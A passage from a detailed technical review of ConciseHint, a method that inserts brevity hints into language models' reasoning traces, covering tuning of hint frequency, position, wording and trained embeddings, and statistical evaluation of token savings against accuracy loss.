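Some newer software is designed to avoid rereading text after an edit, which can weaken the hint. *Context Language Models* describes a patch for SGLang, another serving program, that reuses old results for passages an edit left unchanged. These results are only approximate because they were computed before the edit. With ConciseHint, the text after the hint would keep results computed without the hint. The problem is worse in models with linear-attention layers, which compress everything read so far into a fixed-size running state. In those layers, the patch carries over the old state and skips the inserted text, so the hint can influence later tokens only through the model's other layers. An operator should turn off this kind of reuse when running ConciseHint.

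Ordinary caching can also change what a model writes. Verma found that turning the cache on changed the generated text for 30 to 52% of prompts across three model families. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that reusing results for an unchanged beginning gives identical tokens if the calculations are exactly repeatable and the model always picks the most probable token. Real chips introduce tiny rounding differences, which the paper considers negligible. However, a single different token can change the rest of a trace, and a long trace has thousands of places where this can happen.

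Changing the text does not necessarily make it worse, and Tang and colleagues sampled their outputs at random anyway and averaged over five or ten runs. Still, tests of how much hints reduce accuracy should use the same cache setting with and without hints, and compare averages over several runs.

### Code and use by other researchers

Tang and colleagues posted the paper on 23 June 2025, revised it the next day and released their code. The formulas above come from the revised version.

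Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, compared ConciseHint with their own method on agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and often use tools. They tested question answering with TriviaQA, programming with KodCode, and the use of websites with Mind2Web.

| Model and task | Score without hints | Score with ConciseHint | Change in tokens |
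|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 67.40 | 68.69 | −12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, KodCode | 34.44 | 28.47 | −12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Mind2Web | 36.73 | 35.33 | +11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 73.63 | 67.32 | −13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, KodCode | 31.13 | 25.83 | −12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mind2Web | 24.40 | 17.33 | −13.0% |

These results are much weaker than those Tang and colleagues got on mathematics, where the hints alone cut Qwen3-8B's tokens on GSM8K by 37% with almost no loss of accuracy. The score fell in five of the six agent tests, by up to 7 points, and the hints made Qwen3-8B's output longer on Mind2Web.

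The comparison puts ConciseHint at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method and had little reason to tune it, and because they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. But the results are also consistent with how ConciseHint schedules its hints. The schedule is designed for one long trace, while an agent may write many short outputs. The first hint comes after 128 tokens, so any output shorter than that ends before a hint can affect it.

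## Tuning the strength of the hint

An operator can make ConciseHint stronger or weaker by changing how often the hint appears, where in the chunk it goes and what it consists of. Tang and colleagues tested all three on Qwen3 models. In the tests of frequency and position, they also prompted the model to match the length of its answer to the question's complexity, so the hints were combined with another request for brevity.

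### How often the hint appears

The interval test compares the growing schedule, which starts at 128 tokens, with fixed intervals of 128 and 64. Each cell gives accuracy and the average token count, which includes the question and the hints.

| Schedule | Qwen3-4B, AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, AIME24 | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no hints | 63.67%, 10,755 | 68.00%, 10,693 | 94.56%, 1,263 | 95.72%, 1,353 |
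| Growing from 128 | 67.00%, 9,255 | 69.67%, 9,996 | 94.75%, 839 | 95.51%, 935 |
| Fixed at 128 | 63.33%, 9,036 | 66.67%, 9,757 | 94.44%, 835 | 95.45%, 933 |
| Fixed at 64 | 45.33%, 6,598 | 61.67%, 9,941 | 93.42%, 763 | 95.65%, 908 |

On AIME24, moving from the growing schedule to a hint every 64 tokens lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 67.0% to 45.3% and its token count by 29%. The unmodified model, with neither hints nor prompt, scored 64.3%, 19 points higher than with a hint every 64 tokens. On GSM8K, the same change in schedule lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. Qwen3-8B lost less accuracy on AIME24, 8 points, but used only 55 fewer tokens.

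The reduction is small partly because the token count includes the hints. A hint with its markers is about eight tokens long, so at an interval of 64 tokens, one token in nine belongs to a hint. Hints make up roughly 1,100 tokens of Qwen3-8B's average AIME24 output, compared with about 120 under the growing schedule. The model itself wrote about 1,000 fewer tokens, which shortens the wait, but a 10% reduction does not justify losing 8 points of accuracy.

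The evidence for letting the interval grow is weaker than the evidence against an interval of 64. Compared with a fixed interval of 128, the growing schedule raised AIME24 accuracy by 3.0 points on Qwen3-8B and 3.7 on Qwen3-4B, or about one more correct answer out of 30 for each model, and used 2.4% more tokens. On GSM8K the two schedules gave nearly the same results, since most of those traces end before the interval has grown much.

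When hints come too often, the model may stop without answering. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B was working out the probability that a randomly colored octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where red ones had been. With hints every 64 tokens, it went through the rotations one by one, wrote "Rotation by 135° (3/8 of a full rotation)" and stopped. An operator should count such outputs separately, because they lower the average token count and so look like a saving.

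Compared with the prompt alone, the growing schedule cut Qwen3-4B's average token count by 34% on GSM8K and 14% on the harder AIME24. A fixed interval of 64 cut it by 40% and 39%. When a stronger setting starts to save as large a share of tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, the model is probably abandoning reasoning that it needs.

The growing schedule can also be too strong. On AIME24, DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 63.00% unmodified, 64.67% with the prompt, 61.00% with hints and 58.67% with both. Raising the base interval from 128 to 512 increased the score with both to 62.33%. That change cuts the number of hints in a 7,000-token trace from 13 to 7. Tang and colleagues don't report how many tokens the weaker setting used, but it would probably lose much of the saving on easy questions, because a GSM8K trace of average length for this model would get one hint instead of five.

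Another way to intervene less is to insert text only when the trace seems to need it. In *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a second model checked the trace at regular intervals for signs that the reasoning model was re-verifying an answer without any specific doubt. If it was, the program inserted a reminder, and if the behavior continued, the program forced the reasoning to close. On 560 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 93.0% without intervention. Checking every 128 tokens saved 48% of its tokens with 92.9% accuracy, checking every 256 saved 42% with 92.5%, and checking every 512 saved 34% with 94.1%. Frequent checks did little harm to accuracy here, perhaps because most checks insert nothing.

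### Where the hint goes

Tang and colleagues compared four positions on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-8B. With the prompt alone, the model scored 57.27% and used 6,223 tokens.

| Position of the hint in the chunk | Accuracy | Tokens | Share of the chunk to reread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 56.46% | 3,820 | All |
| Middle | 55.66% | 4,367 | Half |
| Moving from head towards tail | 55.25% | 3,808 | Falls from all to a fifth |
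| Tail | 43.03% | 1,550 | None |

Hints at the tail shortened the output far more than hints at any other position, but accuracy was 12 points lower than with the moving position. Yang and colleagues got 37.5% on GPQA from the same model with reasoning turned off, so hints at the tail seem to remove most of the benefit of reasoning.

The other three positions differ in accuracy by about a point, or two questions out of 198. Tang and colleagues prefer the moving position because it reduces rereading. But with a working cache, it saves less than a second per trace. An operator whose server isn't fully loaded can therefore put every hint at the head, which is simpler and no less accurate.

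Hints near the tail can make the model finish too soon or repeat earlier text, and Tang and colleagues give examples of both. On a question about isomers, the model recalled that benzoquinone has two carbonyl groups, ended its reasoning and answered C. On a question about optical activity, it wrote a "Step-by-step explanation", then wrote the same explanation again after the next hint, several times over.

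The markers around the hint may contribute to the repeated explanations. They normally enclose a message, so the model could treat a hint at the end of the text as a new instruction and start its answer from the beginning. Tang and colleagues didn't test a hint without the markers.

Inserting text at the end of the reasoning doesn't always do this kind of damage. Qian and colleagues put their reminders after everything the model had written so far, at a line break where possible. Reminders without forced closes cut token use by 16% on Qwen3-8B and 3% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and accuracy rose slightly on both. Qian and colleagues also worded their reminder more gently than ConciseHint's, suggesting that the model may be repeating itself and asking it to judge whether its recent checks were useful. They used a system prompt to tell the model in advance to expect these reminders.

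*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) also inserts text at the tail, and it compares different points at which to pause the model. Its controller, a separate 4-billion-parameter model, is trained to read the trace at each pause and either leave it unchanged or insert one of three sentences. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B when the controller acts at different points.

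| Where the controller acts | MATH-500 | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 85.2%, 2,857 | 50.0%, 10,570 | 32.8%, 5,349 |
| Ends of paragraphs | 88.0%, 1,644 | 56.7%, 5,899 | 42.4%, 2,234 |
| Every 300 tokens | 86.0%, 3,638 | 41.3%, 15,500 | 29.0%, 15,362 |
| Transition words | 71.2%, 999 | 22.7%, 2,828 | 35.5%, 1,069 |

Pausing every 300 tokens made the output longer on all three benchmarks, and nearly three times as long on GPQA-Diamond. Pausing at transition words, where the model is about to change direction, shortened the output drastically but lowered accuracy on AIME24 by 27 points. The comparison favors paragraph ends if the controller was trained to act there and was used at the other points only in the test, but the results are still a good reason to move each insertion to the nearest paragraph break. An operator should also watch for both traces that get longer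 and traces that end too soon.

The hints' position may explain part of the damage at an interval of 64. Even a hint at the start of a 64-token chunk is only 64 tokens away from the next token the model generates, while the growing schedule always leaves at least 128. The hint would be even closer if a program set the interval to 64 but left the base interval at 128, because the position formula would then give −4, which Python interprets as four tokens before the end of the chunk. Tang and colleagues don't state where the hints went in the fixed-interval runs, so the test can't separate the effect of frequent hints from the effect of close ones.

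### What the hint consists of

Tang and colleagues used one wording throughout, so their results don't show how much the words matter. Wen and colleagues wrote three sentences of increasing strength:

- The mildest is "Let's keep only the essential derivation, avoid repetition, and proceed efficiently."
- The middle one asks the model to solve the problem "with the minimum necessary reasoning" and move to the answer.
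- The strongest tells the model that its reasoning is sufficient and that it should state its conclusion and close the trace.

They didn't test each sentence separately, but the controller's training shows what happens when a model uses them too freely. Before training, the controller almost never left a hard problem alone. On the hardest level of MATH-500, it inserted the mildest sentence at 86.9% of pauses and nothing at 0.6%. After training with a reward for correct answers and a smaller bonus for short ones, it inserted nothing at 77.2%. Over the same training, accuracy on a validation set rose from about 79% to 87%, and average length rose from about 1,100 tokens to 1,550. (For the harder MATH-500 problems, Wen and colleagues report that the output got shorter, so the effect on length is less clear than the effect on accuracy.)

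Other controllers that shortened reasoning too aggressively had the same problem. When Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna, a general-purpose model, as the controller, AIME24 accuracy fell from 50.0% to 30.0% and token use fell by 59%. When they doubled the bonus for brevity in training their own controller, accuracy was 30.7% and token use fell by 56%. Both controllers cut token use by 12 to 15 percentage points more than the standard controller, but their accuracy was about 26 points lower.

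### Training the hint embeddings

An operator can also strengthen the hint by training its embedding instead of choosing new words. The words "make answer concise!" determine the embedding's numbers, but a program can adjust those numbers freely to look for a hint that works better than the written one. A set of trained embeddings is usually called a *soft prompt*. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) uses a soft prompt to make a model explore more varied solutions. It describes the standard form as a few trained vectors placed before the question, often starting from the embeddings of a written prompt, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

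ConciseHint-T places the trained vectors inside the trace. The training has four steps:

1. Collect questions with concise worked solutions. Tang and colleagues used MixChain-Z-GSM8K, a set built from the training portion of GSM8K.
2. Insert the hint embeddings into each solution at a fixed interval, starting from the embeddings of the written hint.
3. Have the model predict each token of the solution from the question and everything before it, including the hints.
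4. Adjust the hint embeddings to make the solution's tokens more probable, and repeat.

The quantity that training minimizes is the usual one for language models:

loss = −sum of log P(next solution token | question, solution so far with hints)

Since the model's weights are frozen, training can reduce the loss only by changing the hint embeddings. They therefore come to signal that concise text follows. At inference, the program inserts them into the model's own trace in place of the written hint.

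Tang and colleagues tested this only on Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.87%, 2,458 | 39.33%, 13,570 | 38.18%, 9,191 |
| Written hint | 90.04%, 1,237 | 42.67%, 11,859 | 35.35%, 5,090 |
| Trained hint | 88.01%, 742 | 40.67%, 10,223 | 34.85%, 3,715 |

The trained hint cut tokens by 70% on GSM8K, 25% on AIME24 and 60% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 50%, 13% and 45% for the written one. The training data contained only grade-school problems, so the reductions on the other two benchmarks show that the trained hint also works on different kinds of question. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.9 points. The unmodified model got only about 9% of these questions wrong, so the number of wrong answers rose by almost a third. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, but most of that drop also occurred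 with the written hint.

To get a strength between the two, Tang and colleagues blend the embeddings:

E = a × trained + (1 − a) × original

The hint is the written one when the weight a is 0 and the fully trained one when a is 1. The paper uses α for both this weight and the base interval, so "α = 1" refers to the weight and "set α to 512" refers to the interval.

Token use falls slowly as the weight a rises to 0.6, then faster. On GSM8K, the average was 1,237 tokens at a = 0 and 1,165 at 0.6, then 996, 898, 805 and 742 as the weight rose in steps of 0.1 to 1. A blend that is 60% trained therefore gives only about 15% of the extra saving. GPQA-Diamond shows a similar pattern, with 5,090 tokens at 0, 4,843 at 0.6 and 4,279 at 0.7. An operator can start at 0.6 and raise the weight in small steps.

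*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains embeddings that limit the length of a model's output, starting each one from the average embedding of the words in the corresponding instruction. After training, the ordinary tokens nearest to these embeddings were numbers that matched the limits, such as "50" and "70". The same comparison would be an easy check on a trained hint, though a vector close to a familiar word doesn't necessarily work like that word.

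*INTACT* (2026) replaces written reasoning steps with vectors. A trained encoder turns each question into four blocks of four vectors, and the frozen model continues from those. The vectors depend on the question, whereas ConciseHint-T inserts the same ones everywhere. Neither INTACT nor the previous method repeats a trained request for brevity inside the trace, so their results don't show whether ConciseHint-T would work on models larger than Qwen3-1.7B.

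### A tuning procedure

The interval test shows why an operator should tune on hard problems. Someone who tuned Qwen3-8B on GSM8K alone would choose an interval of 64, which used the fewest tokens there and had the highest accuracy of the three schedules. On AIME24, accuracy with the same setting was 8 points lower than with the growing schedule.

The operator also has to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up, because there may be no setting that saves tokens without lowering accuracy. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tried nine thresholds for an alarm that stops a model's reasoning early. Accuracy and token use rose and fell together across the whole range, and no threshold gave higher accuracy than letting the model finish. Inserted hints have sometimes raised accuracy, as in several AIME24 results above, but an operator shouldn't count on it.

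Qian and colleagues calibrated their forced closes in a way that also suits hints. They used 100 easier problems and 100 harder ones, from past AIME papers, none of which appeared in the final test. For each setting, they counted the harm:

harm = number of questions answered correctly without intervention and incorrectly with it

They then chose the most aggressive setting whose harm was within a fixed tolerance of the lowest harm at any setting. For Qwen3-8B, this setting closed 161 of the 200 traces early, which made one correct answer wrong and three wrong answers correct. Counting these changes separately is useful because gains on some questions can hide losses on others.

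For ConciseHint, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Set the largest acceptable accuracy cost. Collect held-out problems of the hardest kind the model will meet, and a set of typical ones.
2. Run the unmodified model on them several times. Record correct answers, tokens and outputs without an answer. Some answers will change between runs by chance, and the later comparisons have to allow for that.
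3. Add any prompt for brevity that will be in use, and run the model again. The prompt is part of the total strength, as DeepSeek-R1-14B's results show.
4. Start with the written hint and a base interval of 512. Put the first hint after the model's opening word and later ones at the head of each chunk.
5. Compare the results with the unmodified model's on the same questions, and read some of the traces that changed from right to wrong.
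6. If the cost is acceptable, reduce the base interval to 256 and then 128. In a 7,000-token trace, each step adds three hints. There is little reason to go below 128.
7. If 128 is still safe and the server accepts embeddings, train the hint and raise its weight from 0.6.
8. When accuracy falls by more than the limit, go back one step. Confirm that setting on fresh questions, because the tuning questions will tend to flatter it.

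Changing one control at a time shows which one reduced accuracy. It helps to count the failure signs after each change, because they can appear before average accuracy moves much. A program can detect outputs with no final answer, and reasoning traces that are only a small fraction as long as the unmodified model's on the same question. *Know When to Stop* (2026) detects repetition with simple text patterns and counts of recurring word sequences, without a trained detector. The unmodified model sometimes repeats itself too, so repetition is best measured as an increase over that model's rate. Intervening too strongly often makes a model loop. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found loops when it steered a model's internal state too strongly, without inserting any text.

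A setting that works for one model may not suit another. Compared with the unmodified models, the fixed interval of 64 lowered Qwen3-4B's score on AIME24 by 19 points and Qwen3-8B's by 3. Qian and colleagues' calibration gave thresholds of 0.25 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so a forced close required six times as much evidence of repetition in the second model. An operator who changes the model, the prompt or the kind of question should repeat the procedure, starting from the weakest setting.

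## Measuring the saving and the accuracy cost

A test of an insertion method has to measure both how many tokens it saves and how much accuracy it loses. Most of ConciseHint's token savings are too large to be due to chance. Its effects on accuracy are much less certain, because many of the reported gains and losses are smaller than the variation between two runs of the same model.

### Setting up the test

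A fair test has five parts:

1. Run the unmodified model, the model with a plain "Be concise" prompt and the model with the intervention on the same questions. Keep the sampling settings, output limit and serving software the same.
2. Run each version several times with different random seeds (a seed fixes the sequence of random choices).
3. Score the final answer, and mark a missing answer as wrong.
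4. Count every token, including inserted text, trial answers and anything a second model generates.
5. Save the result for each question as well as the average.

The unmodified model should be run in the same test as the hinted one because published scores for the same model differ. On GPQA-Diamond, Tang and colleagues got 55.05% from DeepSeek-R1-14B, while Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, got 60.6% from what appears to be the same model at the same temperature. Comparing a hinted model with another paper's baseline could lead an operator to mistake a gap like that for the effect of the hint. Software is one possible cause, since Verma cites a survey in which changing only the serving program changed a distilled reasoning model's GSM8K score by up to 16.6 points. ConciseHint also sends the trace to the server in chunks, so the unmodified model should go through the same loop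 with an empty hint.

The output limit can also distort the comparison. In Verma's test with reasoning off, Qwen3-8B reached a 256-token limit on 59% of GSM8K questions and scored 51.55%. With a 1,024-token limit, it reached the limit on 0.2% and scored 93.18%. A tight limit lowers the unmodified model's score most, because its traces are longer, and this can hide the accuracy lost to an intervention. In *Concise-9B*, the model retrained for brevity solved only 4 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the original under a limit of 32,000 thinking tokens, but that limit had stopped the original on 213 problems and the retrained model on 93. When the unfinished traces could continue to 80,000 tokens, the gap grew to 25.

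Marking unfinished answers wrong is still right for an operator who will enforce the same token limit in use, but the share of unfinished answers should appear next to the score. Luo and Chen (2026) report this share in *DoubtLess*, where unmodified Qwen3-32B reached its limit of 32,768 tokens in 13% of runs on AIME 2025 questions. Tang and colleagues report neither an overall limit nor the share of unfinished answers.

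The scoring program needs checking as well. Verma scored one set of GSM8K outputs with three rules for finding the answer in the text, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A request for brevity could lead a model to leave out the phrase or box that the program looks for. Reading some of the answers marked wrong would reveal this.

Tang and colleagues count the tokens in the question, the trace, the hints and the answer, which is a fair total. To estimate waiting time, an operator also needs the number of tokens the model generated itself. Methods that interrupt the trace to ask for a trial answer use extra tokens on each one, about 48 in *Concise-9B*. A trial answer every 2,048 tokens adds about 2% to the trace, but one every 128 would add 38%.

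The average saving should cover all the questions. Luo and Chen note that earlier work measured the saving only on questions that the model solved both with and without the intervention. That measure leaves out many of the hardest questions, including those where the intervention turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### ConciseHint's main results

Tang and colleagues ran GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond five times each and AIME24 ten times. They compared the hint with two prompts. One adds "Be concise." to the question. The other, the adaptive prompt from the interval and position tests, reads "The lower the complexity, the more concise your answer should be." Each table cell gives accuracy and average tokens.

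| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | "Be concise." | Adaptive prompt | Hint | Hint and adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.81%, 2,381 | 94.60%, 1,597 | 94.56%, 1,263 | 94.74%, 1,213 | 94.75%, 839 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.86%, 2,382 | 95.78%, 1,822 | 95.72%, 1,353 | 95.53%, 1,489 | 95.51%, 935 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, GSM8K | 95.03%, 981 | 94.92%, 770 | 94.18%, 627 | 94.87%, 713 | 93.31%, 573 |
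| Qwen3-4B, AIME24 | 64.33%, 11,634 | 64.33%, 10,929 | 63.67%, 10,755 | 66.67%, 10,523 | 67.00%, 9,255 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME24 | 64.67%, 11,725 | 66.67%, 11,371 | 68.00%, 10,693 | 67.33%, 11,228 | 69.67%, 9,996 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, AIME24 | 63.00%, 9,210 | 63.00%, 8,521 | 64.67%, 7,597 | 61.00%, 7,623 | 58.67%, 6,645 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 53.13%, 7,463 | 54.04%, 6,201 | 52.32%, 5,236 | 48.12%, 4,319 | 51.62%, 3,150 |
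| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 56.87%, 8,508 | 56.67%, 7,416 | 57.27%, 6,223 | 57.98%, 5,533 | 55.25%, 3,808 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, GPQA-Diamond | 55.05%, 5,036 | 56.26%, 4,677 | 52.93%, 4,227 | 54.95%, 3,669 | 52.63%, 3,023 |

The paper's abstract reports a 65% reduction in length on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B "with nearly no accuracy loss". That result uses the hint and the adaptive prompt together. The hint alone saves 49% and the prompt alone saves 47%. An operator who already uses the prompt would save another 424 tokens per question, or 18% of the original length, by adding the hint. Those 424 tokens are the fair measure of the benefit of the extra engineering, since the prompt needs no loop, no access to the trace and no cache.

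On GSM8K, the adaptive prompt saves more than the hint on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-14B. On GPQA-Diamond, the hint saves 27 to 42%, compared with 16 to 30% for the prompt. Using both always saves the most.

Some figures in the paper's text disagree with its table. The text gives a 64.7% saving for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with both, but the token counts work out to 60.7%. For DeepSeek-R1-14B with both, the text gives 537 tokens on GSM8K and 7,169 on AIME24, while the table has 573 and 6,645. The text also gives AIME24 accuracies of 64.47% and 69.97%, while the table has 64.67% and 69.67%. The table's accuracies are more likely to be right, because a score from ten runs of 30 questions must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point, and the text's figures are not.

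### Separating accuracy changes from chance

A model that samples its tokens at random can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that single-run scores varied by 5 to 15 points, most widely on AIME24 and AMC. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored from 41.7% to 65.0% on AIME24 depending only on the seed.

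Averaging over runs reduces this variation. The usual measure of what remains is the standard error, the typical size of the error that chance leaves in a result. For the difference between two methods, it is at most

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of answers per method. On AIME24, n is 300 and accuracy is about 65%, which gives 3.9 points. On GPQA-Diamond, five runs of 198 questions give 990 answers and a standard error of about 2.2 points. On GSM8K, with 6,595 answers, it is only 0.4. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least twice its standard error before it counts as evidence.

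| Change from the unmodified model | Difference in points | Standard error, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME24, hint | +2.3 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME24, hint and prompt | +5.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, AIME24, hint and prompt | −4.3 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond, hint | −5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, hint and prompt | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, GSM8K, hint and prompt | −1.7 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

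The 2.3-point gain on AIME24 is therefore no evidence that hints improve reasoning. Each method would need about 110 runs for a gain of that size to reach two standard errors. DeepSeek-R1-14B's 4.3-point loss on AIME24 could also be due to chance, as could most of its recovery when Tang and colleagues raised the base interval.

The clearest accuracy loss in the table is on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where the hint and prompt together lowered DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy from 95.03% to 93.31%. Tang and colleagues call this loss minor, but it means about a third more wrong answers and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The adaptive prompt alone accounts for about half of the drop. For Qwen3-4B, the data do support the claim of almost no loss on GSM8K.

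The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that all questions are equally hard. In practice, a model answers some questions correctly every time and others never, and those questions add no variation between runs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) sampled 128 answers per AIME24 question and split them into 16 evaluations of eight runs each. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 from the formula. *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization* (2026) used the same numbers of runs as Tang and colleagues on AIME 2025 and GPQA, and its standard errors for a single score were typically 2 points or less. Even with 32 runs on 30 AIME questions, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) treats differences of a point or less as noise.

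Qwen3-4B's 5-point drop on GPQA-Diamond is probably real, since the true standard error is likely to be smaller than 2.2 points. However, Tang and colleagues tried the hint alone on twelve combinations of model and benchmark, including those with Qwen3-1.7B, and there is about a one in four chance that at least one of the twelve would differ this much by luck. The score of 48.12% is also slightly odd, because no whole number of correct answers out of 990 gives it, while every other GPQA-Diamond score in the table is possible. It may be a harmless misprint, since the nearest possible scores are 48.08% and 48.18%.

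The same model scored 51.62% with both the hint and the prompt, 3.5 points higher than with the hint alone, even though its output was shorter. If the hint lowered accuracy only by cutting tokens, the shorter output should have scored lower. But the difference is only 1.6 standard errors, so the size of the hint's effect remains uncertain.

### Results on new questions

Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of how a method performs on the test questions. An operator usually wants to know how it will perform on other questions of the same kind, and generalizing to those questions adds uncertainty. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model's different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces only the prediction noise.

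Comparing the methods question by question reduces the data noise, because a hard question lowers both scores. For each question, the operator subtracts the share of correct answers without the hint from the share with it. The standard error for new questions is then

standard error = s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of those differences and N is the number of questions. This covers both kinds of noise. With only 30 questions it is itself a rough estimate.

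Wang shows that matching two models' results by question and averaging over many runs makes smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant with one run per model and no matching. With matching and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

Tang and colleagues publish only averages, so readers can't calculate s for their tests. If the hint's true effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, the standard error would rise from 3.9 to 4.7 points on AIME24 and from 2.2 to 2.5 on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3-4B's drop on science questions would then be exactly two standard errors, which is borderline.

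A method may still reduce accuracy even when the measured difference could be chance. Even without the uncertainty about new questions, Qwen3-4B's AIME24 result with the hint is consistent with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 10. To support a claim that accuracy is unchanged, a test has to rule out any loss larger than a margin set in advance. ConciseHint has no such test, but *Concise-9B* reports one on 8,983 problems. Its retrained model scored 0.20 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.36, which established equivalence within 1 point.

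Token savings have sampling error too. With three runs of 30 AIME questions, Luo and Chen's 95% intervals for the change in tokens mostly extend 6 to 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Tang and colleagues used more runs but report no intervals. The true saving behind their 4% figure for Qwen3-8B on AIME24 may therefore be close to zero, but the savings of 27% or more on the other two benchmarks are far too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

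### Why the saving depends on the questions

The next table gives the percentage of tokens saved compared with the unmodified model. Each cell lists Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-14B in that order.

| Intervention | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 33, 24, 22 | 17, 13, 7 | 6, 3, 7 |
| Adaptive prompt | 47, 43, 36 | 30, 27, 16 | 8, 9, 18 |
| Hint | 49, 37, 27 | 42, 35, 27 | 10, 4, 17 |
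| Hint and adaptive prompt | 65, 61, 42 | 58, 55, 40 | 20, 15, 28 |

The savings are large on school mathematics and small on AIME24. Tang and colleagues explain the difference with the assumption behind their schedule, which is that reasoning on hard questions contains less redundant text.

The paper's own GPQA-Diamond results don't fit an explanation based on difficulty well. Qwen3-8B's outputs are more than three times as long on GPQA-Diamond as on GSM8K, yet the hint saves almost the same share, 35% compared with 37%. The model also gets fewer questions right on GPQA-Diamond than on AIME24. If difficulty explained the saving, the saving on GPQA-Diamond should be much closer to the one on AIME24, whether difficulty is measured by output length or accuracy.

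*Concise-9B* measured redundancy by stopping Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 thinking tokens and making it answer. On the hard set, 54% of the thinking came after the answer had settled. The figure was 64% on a more mixed set, which included easier mathematics, science, logic and programming. Hard problems therefore have a smaller share of removable text, but the difference is modest. It almost disappears among traces that ended with the right answer, where the figures are 65% for the hard set and 67% for the mixed set. Much of the gap comes from traces that reached the token limit before the answer had settled.

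Averages also hide large differences between questions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes two of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MATH-500. One, for a problem about where the logarithm of x² is defined, has 86 steps, but a judge could recover the answer from the first step. In the other, for a harder problem about converting between number bases, every step was necessary. These examples fit Tang and colleagues' explanation, but they were selected, so they don't show how common either case is.

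ConciseHint's growing interval explains part of the pattern, since long traces get fewer hints per token. With the adaptive prompt, replacing the growing interval with a fixed one of 64 tokens raised Qwen3-4B's saving on AIME24 from 20% to 43% but greatly reduced accuracy. On GSM8K, the saving rose only from 65% to 68%. The interval can't be the whole cause, because "Be concise." has no schedule and shows the same pattern. A prompt to think within 8,000 tokens, used by Fan and colleagues, also shows it, saving 16 to 31% on MATH-500 and 3 to 15% on AIME24 across four models.

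The wording of the request may matter more. Luo and Chen prompt the model to go straight to the answer and not to derive or check a result again once it has one. On Qwen3-32B, this saved 30% on AIME 2024 and 28% on AIME 2025. Accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher, which is within the noise. The prompt saved only 13% on problems from HMMT, another high-school competition and the hardest mathematics set in their test. The comparison with Tang and colleagues is loose because their models were all smaller. But it suggests that long AIME traces contain plenty of repeated checking, and that a general request to be concise doesn't remove much of it. Nobody has tried Luo and Chen's wording as a repeated hint.

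On science questions, the savings are large but the effect on accuracy varies. The hint alone lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.0 points, raised Qwen3-8B's by 1.1 and left DeepSeek-R1-14B's almost unchanged. With the adaptive prompt added, all three models scored 1.5 to 2.4 points below their unmodified versions. None of these losses is clearly distinguishable from noise by itself, and their average of 1.9 points is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

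Prompts can also reduce accuracy on science questions. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the 8,000-token prompt lowered the GPQA-Diamond scores of the distilled DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters by 7.0, 7.6 and 3.5 points, while saving 23 to 33% of their tokens. With 16 answers per question, the standard error is at most 1.3 points, so these losses are well beyond what chance would produce on the questions tested. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost no accuracy but saved only about 1% of its tokens. An operator whose model answers science questions should therefore test the prompt as carefully as the hint.

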